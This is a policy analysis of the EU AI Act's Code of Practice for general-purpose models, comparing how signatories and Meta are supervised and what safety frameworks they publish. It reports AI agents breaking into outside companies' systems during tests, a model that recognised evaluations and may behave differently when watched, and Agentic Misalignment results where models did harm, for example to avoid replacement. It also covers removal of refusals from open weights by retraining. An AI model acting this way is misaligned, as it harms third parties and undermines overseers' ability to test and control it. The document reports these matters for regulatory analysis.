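The wording supports the drafters' view that risks must be linked to advanced capabilities, but it doesn't justify dismissing fundamental rights as a category. For example, a very capable model might infer people's political views or health from scattered posts far better than older models could. The final text handles this case properly, because the company has to consider the risk and its link to the model's capabilities. It offers much less protection to people harmed by ordinary bias, who have to rely on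 other parts of the Act and on anti-discrimination law.

The critics' complaint about secrecy still applies to the final version. The CAIDP, a digital-rights group, objected that the third draft required companies to publish only contact details, which others could use to request further information. The final transparency chapter has the same basic arrangement. The Act does not require providers to publish their technical documentation either, so the Code does not fall short of the law here, but it does not add the public disclosure these groups wanted.

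### Models that anyone can download

The Act exempts open-source models from the two documentation duties on the theory that anyone can inspect a model whose weights and architecture are public. The exemption does not cover copyright, since the weights do not show which books or pictures a company trained on.

The exemption for open-source models does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. The third draft of the Code applied the same rule, as the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains, and so does the final Code. Lawmakers acknowledged in Recital 112 of the AI Act that a provider may find it harder to take the necessary measures after releasing a model as open source.

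Withdrawal is the hardest of those measures, because copies people have already downloaded will keep working. The company can only remove the file from its website and change the licence for future users.

The safety chapter has no special solution for this. Before it proceeds, a signatory must make sure that the risks will remain acceptable, so most of the work for an open model has to be done before release. A company could therefore correctly decide that a model is safe enough to offer through its own website but not to publish for download.

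Safeguards are also less effective once a model's weights are public. Many companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with a copy can often reverse this with a little further training. The Code requires signatories to test any safeguards they rely on against such attacks. The developer of an open model must more or less assume that someone will remove the refusals, and assess how dangerous the model would be without them. Removing dangerous material from the training data may work better, because an attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge.

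A person who removes a model's safeguards will rarely reach the one-third threshold in the Commission's guidelines and take over the developer's duties. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training computation is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Retraining the model on 100 million tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^20 operations (6 × 4.05 × 10^11 parameters × 10^8 tokens), roughly one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. Meta would remain the only company with a provider's duties for the model, even though someone else had made it more dangerous.

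Monitoring is more manageable. A developer can search public forums, code repositories and known malware for signs of misuse, and follow what outside researchers find. The chapter does not expect it to observe the private use of downloaded copies. If Meta signed, it would also have to monitor any systemic-risk Llama model used in its own AI assistant. This would reveal something about ordinary use but little about criminals, who have good reason to use their own copies.

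The same lack of information affects incident reports. A full report includes the inputs that led to the harm, which the developer of a downloaded model may never obtain. The chapter allows for this by letting companies report to the best of their knowledge and record what is missing.

The duties to protect a model from theft end once the company publishes the weights, but they still matter during development. If thieves took the weights before the company finished its risk assessment, the public would in effect get a model that the company might have decided not to release.

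Open-weight developers therefore have a heavier burden before release and a lighter one afterwards. This comes from the AI Act rather than the Code, because Article 55 makes developers responsible for systemic risks from the use of their models, however they release them.

### What would settle the dispute

A Commission decision against a company that has not signed the Code could provide the clearest answer. For example, the Commission could fine such a company for breaching Article 55 because it tested a frontier model thoroughly but only with its own staff. If the company challenged the fine, the EU courts, which have unlimited jurisdiction to review it under Article 101, would have to decide whether the Act itself requires external evaluation. If the Commission instead accepted the internal tests as adequate, it would effectively concede that the Code asks for more than the Act on this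 point.

Meta would find it difficult to challenge the Code directly in court. EU courts generally review only acts with binding legal effects, and the Code is voluntary. The 2026 amendments make a challenge even less likely to succeed because they confirm that codes have limited legal effect.

Some of the copyright questions can reach the Court of Justice by another route. In 2025 a Hungarian court referred a case between the publisher Like Company and Google over a chatbot's use of press articles. The ruling matters for what a copyright policy has to achieve, but not directly for whether a company must have a complaints procedure.

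The AI Office could also change the Code. The drafters recommended reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. If a new version made external evaluation optional, much of the practical dispute would disappear, but the change might reflect a political compromise and be weak evidence of what Article 55 meant all along.

A harmonised standard would have more legal weight than a revised Code, because companies that follow it receive a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, which signatories of the Code do not. If European standards bodies let companies choose between internal and external testing, a company could test internally, and the authorities would have to prove that this was not enough.

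## Are signatories supervised differently?

When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, it told companies that supervision would be easier if they signed and closer if they did not. The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026, so there are now about four months of practice to compare with those statements. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed. The Commission has said very little about how it supervises Microsoft, Google, Amazon or Meta.

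### What the Commission promised

The European Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and its guidelines of July 2025 partly explain what this means. The Commission would concentrate on checking whether signatories follow the Code. Other companies might receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about how they comply with the AI Act.

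A signatory sends the AI Office its safety framework and model reports unprompted, while a company outside the Code can keep similar documents until the AI Office requests them. The company outside the Code would therefore receive more requests even if the AI Office trusted both equally. Counting requests alone would exaggerate the difference in burden, since the signatory has already done much of the writing.

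In its questions and answers on the Code, the Commission promised signatories some leniency at the start. If a signatory did not manage to carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would not treat this as a broken commitment or reproach the company for violating the Act. It would assume good faith and help the company reach full compliance. This leniency ended on 2 August 2026.

The promise was worth less than it seemed, because the Commission could not fine any model provider during that year. It mainly helped companies that feared later consequences, for example if a shortcoming from early 2026 continued after enforcement began. Companies outside the Code may also have been supervised gently in the first year. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, calls supervision before August 2026 "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI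 Office's first requests for information* and does not limit this to signatories.

Signing could also help a company that later breaks the law, because the Commission considers commitments made under the Code when it sets a fine. Article 101 lists these commitments alongside the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, but it does not guarantee a reduction or specify its size. A signatory that had tried to keep its commitments could reasonably expect a lower fine. If it had ignored them, it would have a weak case for a reduction, and the Commission might even count that against it.

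Article 101 gives commitments that a provider offers during an enforcement case, and that the Commission then makes binding, the same weight as commitments made in the Code. Meta could therefore still earn some credit without signing the Code, but only after an enforcement case against it had begun.

### The Signatory Taskforce

The clearest privilege of signatories is membership in the taskforce that the AI Office chairs. The Vademecum contains the taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members. Meta is not a member because the taskforce is made up of signatories and Meta did not sign the code.

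The AI Act does not mention the taskforce, which cannot change the Act or decide whether a company has complied with it. Its members do, however, hear early how the AI Office interprets the Code, and can respond. At the July 2026 meeting, for example, the AI Office said it would accept marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances. A signatory with such a clause in its framework could argue for it or start rewriting it before enforcement began. Meta could not argue its case at the meeting, though it could read accounts afterwards.

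This example also shows that companies can have access to the AI Office without being treated leniently. The members gained a form of legal certainty by learning more about what the office expected of them, but they learned that it would be strict.

The AI Office can still talk to Meta, since Article 91 allows it to start a "structured dialogue" with any model provider before it sends a request for information. A company that wants to discuss an unreleased model may even prefer a private conversation to a meeting with its competitors. But Meta misses the chance to hear its competitors' questions and to influence an interpretation that the AI Office may later use to assess every provider.

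Mätzler's account suggests that the AI Office does use the Code in this way. He writes that the office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters by another route. Legally, a company that has not signed must comply with the Act, not with the chapters. If he is right, Meta, which has not signed, has to follow a discussion it cannot take part in.

### The first requests for information

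The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, require corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. It began with two sets of requests for information.

In one set of questions, on safety and security, the Commission asked how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes these questions, drawing on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology.

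The other set of requests concerned copyright and training data. According to a legal note on Mondaq, a site that republishes law-firm articles, it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. In Euractiv's wording, either omission was enough, so a company that had taken part in the talks could still have received a request because it had not published its summary.

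Sources disagree about the date of the requests. Mätzler gives 24 August 2026 and Mondaq 29 August. The earlier date must be right or nearly right, because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. The same day, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesman as saying that companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

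### Did companies have to answer?

According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". EU competition law distinguishes between a simple request, which a company may decline to answer, and a request by formal decision, which it must answer. The 2026 amendments brought the same distinction into the AI Act. Under the new Article 75a, a simple request creates "no obligation to provide the information requested", although any reply must be correct and not misleading (reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

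But Article 75a covers AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. The power to question a company about the model itself comes from Article 91, which the European Commission's *Article 91* page places in a separate section on providers of general-purpose AI models. Information requests under Article 91 are always mandatory. A provider can be fined for failing to respond or for giving incomplete or misleading information, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request is "finable on its own".

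The August requests were therefore legally binding, despite the word "simple" in their title. In practice, a company that misses the first deadline seems to get another chance. According to Euractiv, the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one, and a company that ignores the second risks a fine. "Simple" may just have been the AI Office's name for the first, milder step.

### Who received them

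The Commission did not publish a list of recipients, and news reports differ on what the figure of more than 30 companies covers. Borak and Boursorama use it for the requests as a whole, Arab 48 links it to safety measures, and Euractiv and Mondaq apply it to the requests about copyright. The copyright reading is more plausible, because far fewer than 30 companies are likely to develop models with systemic risk. The Code's drafters had assumed between 5 and 15 such companies.

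At least nine of the 31 or more companies that received copyright requests had not signed the Code. On 9 September it had 21 full signatories, plus xAI, and the minimum of nine assumes that all 22 received a request. The real number is probably higher, since signatories are more likely to have been in contact with the AI Office.

The copyright requests are the best evidence that openness leads to lighter supervision. A company could avoid a request by publishing its summary and talking to the AI Office. Signing the Code makes such talks more likely, but it was not a condition, so a company that had refused to sign could also avoid a request. Every provider must by law publish the summary anyway.

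Virkkunen gave a similar reason for not questioning every provider. She told Euractiv that the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them in recent months. She did not say that those providers were signatories.

Virkkunen's later comments make the safety requests look broader. In November she said that they had gone to "the biggest companies", according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also described the use of external experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act, although the Act's text leaves more room for internal testing. If the AI Office shares her view, Meta will face the question of external evaluation even if it never signs the Code, so refusing to sign will have gained it little on this point.

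### OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first identified recipients of its requests in October, when Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. Until then it had confirmed only the number of requests, as cash.ch noted. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

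The Commission had already been talking to OpenAI and Anthropic, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* on 31 July, two days before enforcement began. The AI Office then judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

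Virkkunen most likely revealed two recipients of the August requests, since the subjects she listed in Dublin (security, external evaluation and monitoring) are those of the August safety set. This is not entirely clear, because Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests that the requests she described followed a meeting of the Commission's scientific panel on 9 October, rather than being the August ones.

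The AI Office sent both companies further questions on Friday, 6 November. Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture. She said the Commission did not know how many incidents there had been or which had happened in Europe, and had learned of some from the press. She added that companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

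According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission's new questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The AI Office apparently lacks the basic facts about the incidents, even though signatories have agreed to fixed deadlines for reporting serious ones. The companies may have reported too little, or some of the incidents may not have met the definition of a serious incident, in which case the companies had no duty to report them. The Commission has not said which explanation is right.

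Some lawyers also question whether the Act applies at all, arguing that it covers only models on the market, not models in testing. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules to the test phase itself, but that the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

Signing may make supervision more demanding on this point. The safety chapter covers risks during development as well as after release, so OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to argue that the Commission has no right to ask about their tests. A company that had not signed could rely entirely on the narrower reading of the Act. The Commission could also expect OpenAI and Anthropic to explain whether they had kept their commitments.

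In November, Virkkunen described requests for information as the first step, which an investigation could follow, so Punto Informatico goes too far in calling the requests an investigation. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal case or a fine against any model provider under the Act.

In an open letter to EU leaders, the AI governance and safety organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged the Commission to take stronger action where necessary, up to fining companies and removing models from the market. They also wanted the EU to get better at checking what companies tell it, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. The same problem exists with signatories, because they write their own model reports, although these contain more detail than a reply to a short questionnaire.

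### Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta

There is no public confirmation that any of the four received a request. When Euractiv asked Google and Meta in August, neither replied immediately. All four are large enough to fit Virkkunen's description of "the biggest companies", but she did not name any of them as a recipient.

According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen mentioned Meta and Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, when she spoke to the scientific panel in October about companies that had lost control of AI agents. Borak's report had also linked Meta to the summer's hacking incidents. But when Virkkunen announced the November questions, she named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

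Meta refused to sign, and the AI Office has not questioned it in public, which suggests that refusing has not led to visibly closer scrutiny. But the AI Office may have questioned Meta privately, or considered its incident less serious. It also has fewer Meta models to examine for now, because Meta's older Llama models have until August 2027 to comply.

### The maximum fine

The law caps fines at 3% of a company's turnover in the preceding financial year, whether or not the company has signed the code. Meta reported revenue of about 201 billion dollars for 2025, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, about 403 billion.

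| Company | Signed the Code? | Revenue in 2025 | Maximum fine (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No | $201 billion | About $6.0 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | Yes | $403 billion | About $12.1 billion |

The calculation assumes that the Commission would use the revenue of the whole group. Google's maximum fine is about twice Meta's because Alphabet has more revenue. Even if the Commission halved Google's maximum fine to give it credit for its commitments, Google would pay about as much as Meta would if fined the maximum.

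A fine for a late or incomplete reply to a request for information would presumably be far below these ceilings, because the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

### Has signing made supervision lighter?

There is no good evidence so far that signatories are supervised differently, at least among developers of the most advanced models. The only companies the Commission has named as recipients of its questions are signatories, and it has questioned them twice. Signing therefore does not protect a company from questions when something goes wrong. These cases do not show that signing counts against a company, though, because both companies had serious incidents that any regulator would want to understand.

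In its August safety requests, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluations and monitoring. Signatories already have to describe these in the documents they send to the Office, which would have had little reason to ask again if those documents had been enough. Some of the gaps in the documents may date from the lenient first year, in which case signatories could receive fewer questions as their reports improve.

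Anthropic's experience before August supports the same conclusion. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had signed the Code almost a year earlier, but this evidently did not settle how much access the EU would get, or when.

The formal procedure is no easier for signatories either. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, at every level available to the provider's own employees. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. These powers cover all providers of general-purpose AI models.

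Signing probably helps with ordinary supervision. A signatory has a standard format for its reports and regular contact with the AI Office, and does not have to persuade the AI Office that its basic method is acceptable. This may well save work for a company with no serious incidents. But any company that publishes what the law requires and answers informal questions can also get some of these benefits.

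A fair test would compare Google with Meta only on models released since August 2025. It would measure how many requests each company received, how long each spent answering them, and any demands for access to models. It would also have to include Google's work on its framework and model reports, which Meta may avoid.

Almost all of this information is confidential. The Commission has not published the questions, the replies or the full list of recipients, and the AI Office holds its informal talks with companies in private. The unredacted frameworks and model reports are not public either. If the Commission opens formal proceedings against a company, that company can see the documents behind the preliminary findings, with business secrets removed. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted file, and they may not share what they read.

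## What the companies did after August 2025

The AI Office's dealings with the four companies are mostly confidential, so the best evidence of whether signing had an effect is in the companies' own publications. If the Code changed how a signatory works, its newer safety documents should differ from its older ones and from Meta's. All four companies had safety procedures before the Code was final, so those procedures are the baseline for the comparison.

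### How much was already industry practice

In a 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including the four discussed here. The documents were mainly safety frameworks and model cards, which are short publications on what a model can do and how its developer tested it. They found that at least five companies had published something relevant to most safety measures in the Code's third draft.

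This is an inventory of precedents, and Stelling and colleagues warned against reading it as a check of legal compliance. A sentence about outside testing counts as a match whether the company tests all its models that way or only some. Five companies is also a low threshold. If the study covered thirteen, a measure could meet it even if eight had published nothing on the subject. An individual company might therefore still have had a lot to add.

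Signing mostly added things that public documents don't show, such as deadlines and reports to the AI Office. A company that already tested for dangerous capabilities could start sending the Office its results without changing its published framework.

Comparing Meta with the signatories might understate the Code's influence for a second reason. CSET thought in July 2025 that the safety chapter might shape expectations for frontier AI worldwide. If it did, Meta would have moved towards the Code too, narrowing the gap between it and the signatories.

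### The four companies side by side

Google has a *Frontier Safety Framework*, Microsoft has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Amazon has a *Frontier Model Safety Framework*. Meta's equivalent since April 2026 has been its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest confirmed framework | Third version, September 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 | Second version, April 2026; new name by October |
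| Does it cite the Code? | Unconfirmed | Predates the final Code | Predates the final Code | No (April version) |
| Safety reports on models | Model card and framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Model cards and technical reports for Phi models | Risk evaluation of Nova Premier, July 2025 | Reports on Muse Spark, April 2026, and Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 |
| Training-content summary | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
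| External evaluation | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and others, for Gemini 3 | Unconfirmed | Expert testing of Nova Premier; independence unconfirmed | Apollo Research and outside testers, for Muse Spark |
| Test incident made public | September 2026 | None known | None known | August 2026 |

"Unconfirmed" does not imply either compliance or non-compliance, and the three signatories may have revised their frameworks since the dates shown. Every provider must publish a training-content summary whether or not it signed the code, so the summary does little to distinguish signatories from other companies.

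Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined both Google's Gemini 3 and Meta's Muse Spark. Meta brought in outside evaluators although it had not promised the AI Office that it would, and its trade association had objected to making external evaluation compulsory.

The clearest difference is in how Google and Meta treat harmful manipulation, one of the four risks the Code requires signatories to assess. Google added it to its framework in September 2025, less than two months after signing. Meta's April 2026 framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks (including large-scale scams) and loss of control, but has no category for manipulating the beliefs of large populations. Signing may have changed which risks Google looks for, but Google had already been researching manipulation for some time and might have added it anyway.

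Microsoft and Amazon fit the pattern less well. Their February 2025 frameworks did not list manipulation either, and Microsoft had argued against making companies assess it. Both must now assess it for any model with systemic risk, but they could do so in the framework they give the AI Office without changing the public version.

### Meta's rewritten framework

Meta replaced its first framework on 7 April 2026, almost nine months after it refused to sign the Code. The new framework does not mention the Code, but parts of it closely resemble the Code's text. Meta promises to update the framework at least every twelve months, and whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or Meta's adherence to it, "has been materially undermined". The Code requires signatories to reassess their frameworks on the same grounds and timetable, in nearly the same words. Meta also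 promises to give the responsible director enough human, financial and computational resources, a list close to the Code's own.

The change log shows that Meta's framework became stricter in one respect and more permissive in another. Under the old framework, a model mainly counted as high-risk if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Now it counts if it would "substantially contribute" to one, so more models should need safeguards. But the old framework also required Meta to stop developing models at the highest risk level and not to release those at the second highest. Meta may now proceed in both cases if it has tested safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower", much as the Code allows.

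Meta departs further from the Code in who makes decisions about risk. Its Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, and its Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under him, assign each model a risk level and decide on its deployment. Wang also leads the laboratory that builds the models. The Code's preferred arrangement bars the executive who monitors risk from also running research or product development. A separate governance team periodically reviews Meta's risk management, and the board has oversight. Even so, a signatory with this structure would probably have to justify it to the AI Office.

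By October, Meta was referring to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". It is unclear whether the rules changed along with the name.

### Muse Spark and its safety reports

On 8 April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, its first model since the duties for providers took effect that clearly competed with its rivals' best. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* pointed out that Meta kept the weights to itself, a break with its past. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented the new framework and the safety work on Muse Spark the same day.

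Meta's full report, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is dated 28 April, fourteen business days after the launch. That would have met the Code's extended deadline of fifteen business days for a model report. The comparison is only approximate, because Meta published its report, whereas model reports under the Code go to the regulator and contain more confidential detail.

Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and rated it "high risk" in that area. Meta then added refusals, detection of persistent misuse and monitoring of users over time, and judged the remaining risk moderate or lower. It rated the cyber and loss-of-control risks moderate or lower from the start.

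The report also includes Apollo Research's finding that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had examined before. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Meta investigated and found that this recognition affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to launch.

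Whether a model's test results are acceptable under a company's framework depends heavily on the limits the company sets. In a test called Agentic Misalignment, a model acts as a company's assistant and has the opportunity to do harm, for example to avoid being replaced. Meta's Muse Spark did harm in 47.7% of cases. Meta's framework, dated the day before the launch, gives 50% as an example of an acceptable maximum for models that have reached certain capabilities. Meta may not have needed to apply that limit to Muse Spark, but the model would have passed. When Meta ran the same test on other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. All three companies had signed the Code, so signing it evidently does not guarantee a good result on this test.

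Three months later the figure for Muse Spark 1.1 was 1.1%, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). The new version also solved 92.9% of the tasks in Cybench, which come from professional hacking competitions, compared with 65.4% for its predecessor. Meta could no longer rule out a high cyber risk without safeguards, even though the model solved less than 1% of the tasks in two harder tests. That was a cautious reading of mixed evidence, and no outside authority is known to have required it.

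Outside consultants with long experience in biodefence also supported this report's work on biological risks, and the security company Gray Swan had people try to trick the model into following instructions hidden in other material. It is less certain whether this would satisfy the Code, because a consultant who helps Meta design its tests is not necessarily an independent evaluator free to reach a different conclusion.

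Meta has not always had a full report ready at launch. When it introduced its next, stronger series in October, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) promised a full report with more safety evaluations "soon", and a shorter model card was available in the meantime. According to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), Meta again could not rule out a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and again rated the remaining risk moderate or lower. Meta's framework allows such a delay because it only requires a report "in a timely manner". A signatory to the Code could not wait indefinitely, at least with the version for the AI Office.

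### From closed to open weights

Meta's models did not all stay closed:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Open |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | Undecided at release |
| Muse Wonder | October | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Open |

On 2 September, Meta still planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 but had not decided about 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). It carried out this plan six weeks later by releasing Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. It builds on version 1.2, with extra safety training for use outside Meta's own services, according to a SiliconANGLE report relayed by Arab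 48.

The extra training has to make up for the loss of monitoring. Meta had brought the risks of Muse Spark 1.1 down from "high" partly by watching how people used it, which it cannot do with downloaded copies. Under Meta's April framework, tests for an open release must consider attackers who retrain the model, and a move from closed to open calls for an updated safety report. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reported Meta's statement that Muse Spark Open met the framework's release criteria. That statement does not show how the model performed after testers tried to remove its safeguards, which is the most important result.

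Europeans can probably obtain Muse Spark Open. Its distributors include Nebius, a Dutch company, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer it through their clouds, so all three signatories now distribute a model from Meta, which refused to sign. Whether European companies may build on it depends on the licence. Meta's licences for Llama models that process images had excluded European companies, and Muse Spark Open accepts images, audio and video. The position is clearer for the smaller Muse Glimmer, which Meta published under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence with no such exclusion.

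The closed versions' availability in Europe is harder to establish. Muse Spark powers the Meta AI assistant, which has been available in the EU since 2025, but Meta could use different models in different regions.

TechCentral.ie connected Meta's mix of open and closed models with the Act's open-source exemption. That connection is plausible for Glimmer but doubtful for Muse Spark Open, because the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 42 billion active parameters reaches that threshold after about 40 trillion tokens (10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.2 × 10^10)), which is about as many as Meta used for Llama 4 Scout in 2025. Later rounds of training would add more operations.

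The release pattern also weakens the argument that Meta's open models would make the Code a greater burden for it than for its competitors. Wang has since said that Meta generally does not publish the weights of its most advanced models, for security and performance reasons. Meta is in much the same position with Muse Wonder as Google with Gemini.

### Two incidents during tests

In August 2026, Meta said its models had entered outside companies' systems during tests. In September, Google confirmed a similar event involving its own models. These two cases are the closest thing to a direct comparison between a signatory and a non-signatory, because the events were similar and happened around the same time.

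On 31 July, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

Meta spoke publicly a month before Google, but that does not make it more open. The Act and the Code require companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but not to the public. Google must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and Meta must do so "without undue delay".

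If both companies had learned of their incidents on 20 August, Google's first report would have been due on 25 August. Had Google sent it that day but said nothing in public until September, it would have met the stricter deadline and still looked slower than Meta in the press. A company could also make a prompt public statement without reporting the incident to the regulator.

The comparison favours neither side until it is known when each company learned of the intrusion and when it informed the AI Office and the affected companies. One or both companies may also have had no duty to report, if the incident was not serious enough or had no effect in the EU.

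Meta's framework was not well suited to an event of this kind. It sets risk levels for models that defeat safety tests or evade monitoring. An intrusion into another company's systems is closer to a model breaking out of its developer's boundaries, which the framework lists as an "emerging" risk that Meta did not yet consider ready for rigorous assessment. The framework also lists a "major incident" as a reason to update a model's safety report, so a revised report would be one visible sign that Meta took the August case seriously.

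### What the public documents leave out

Signatories send their most informative documents to the AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary. Meta's long public reports may therefore make it look more thorough than Amazon or Microsoft, when the difference is in who can read the results.

The same problem affects external evaluation. Microsoft may have hired independent evaluators for a large model and described their work only to the AI Office. Meta has no comparable routine channel to the Office, so publishing is one of the few ways it can show its methods before anyone asks. Meta's approach is more useful to the public, but the AI Office would normally learn more from a complete model report with test samples than from a published document that omits details of the safeguards.

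### California's law as another explanation

California law also gave companies a reason to publish safety documents, whether or not they had signed the EU Code. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The strictest duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. All four companies exceed the revenue threshold.

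If Meta's new framework were mainly a response to the Code, it should resemble the Code where the two sets of rules differ. It often resembles California's law instead:

| Matter | The Code | SB 53 | Meta's April framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation threshold | 10^25, from the Act | 10^26 | 10^26, or high capability in a risk area |
| Harmful manipulation | Compulsory | Not a separate category | Not a separate category |
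| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Compulsory | Covered | Under study |
| External evaluation | Compulsory, with exceptions | Company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | "Where appropriate" |
| Staff who report dangers | Protection from retaliation, as an example of good culture | Anonymous channel with regular updates | Anonymous channel with regular updates |
| Review of the framework | Every twelve months, or sooner if its adequacy is in doubt | Every year | Every twelve months, or sooner if its adequacy is in doubt |

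Meta refused to sign the Code but seems to have drawn on the parts that suited it, as well as on California's SB 53. The clearest sign of SB 53's influence is Meta's computation threshold, which counts "integer or floating point operations" and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the Californian definition does. Meta also plans to give "relevant authorities" summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, as SB 53 requires. Its review clause is closer to the Code.

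California's SB 53 may not have required Google or Meta to report the two incidents within fifteen days. Its definition of a critical safety incident largely depends on death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so an intrusion that hurt nobody during a test could fall outside it.

California's SB 53 also does not easily explain Google's decision to add manipulation to its framework. Google published that version a week before Newsom signed the law, which does not require companies to assess manipulation. The addition is the best public sign so far that the Code itself may have changed a signatory's conduct. The evidence would be stronger if Microsoft's next public framework also included manipulation. Microsoft opposed that requirement in April 2025 and has no duty under California law to adopt it, so the Code would be the most likely reason.

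## What the choices show about outside safety rules

The simplest explanation for the companies' decisions in July 2025 is that Microsoft, Google and Amazon signed the Code because they accept binding safety rules written by outsiders, and Meta refused because it does not. If so, each decision would show the company's doctrine, meaning the view of outside safety rules that its conduct implies, regardless of what it says in public.

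A company's decision about the Code is not enough to establish its attitude to outside safety rules. The AI Act binds all four companies whether or not they sign. The Code is voluntary and signing it has practical benefits, so a company may sign without caring much about safety. The Code also covers copyright and transparency, so a company could reject it over a chapter unrelated to dangerous models.

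A signature is strong evidence that a company accepts outside safety rules only if companies with other attitudes would be much less likely to sign. Suppose that 90% of companies that accept such rules would sign, and that 75% of companies looking only for the cheapest way to comply would sign too. Someone who thought Google equally likely to be either kind of company would, after it signed, raise the chance that it accepts outside rules from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.75), or about 55%. The percentages are invented, but a signature will change the estimate little as long as both kinds of company have good reasons to sign.

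The companies have faced at least five similar decisions since 2023, under different governments and terms. If their responses to the Code reflect a doctrine, it should be visible in those decisions too.

### Five other instruments

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI developers, including all four companies. The developers promised, among other things, to have independent experts do some of the security testing of new models before release. Apple joined a year later, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

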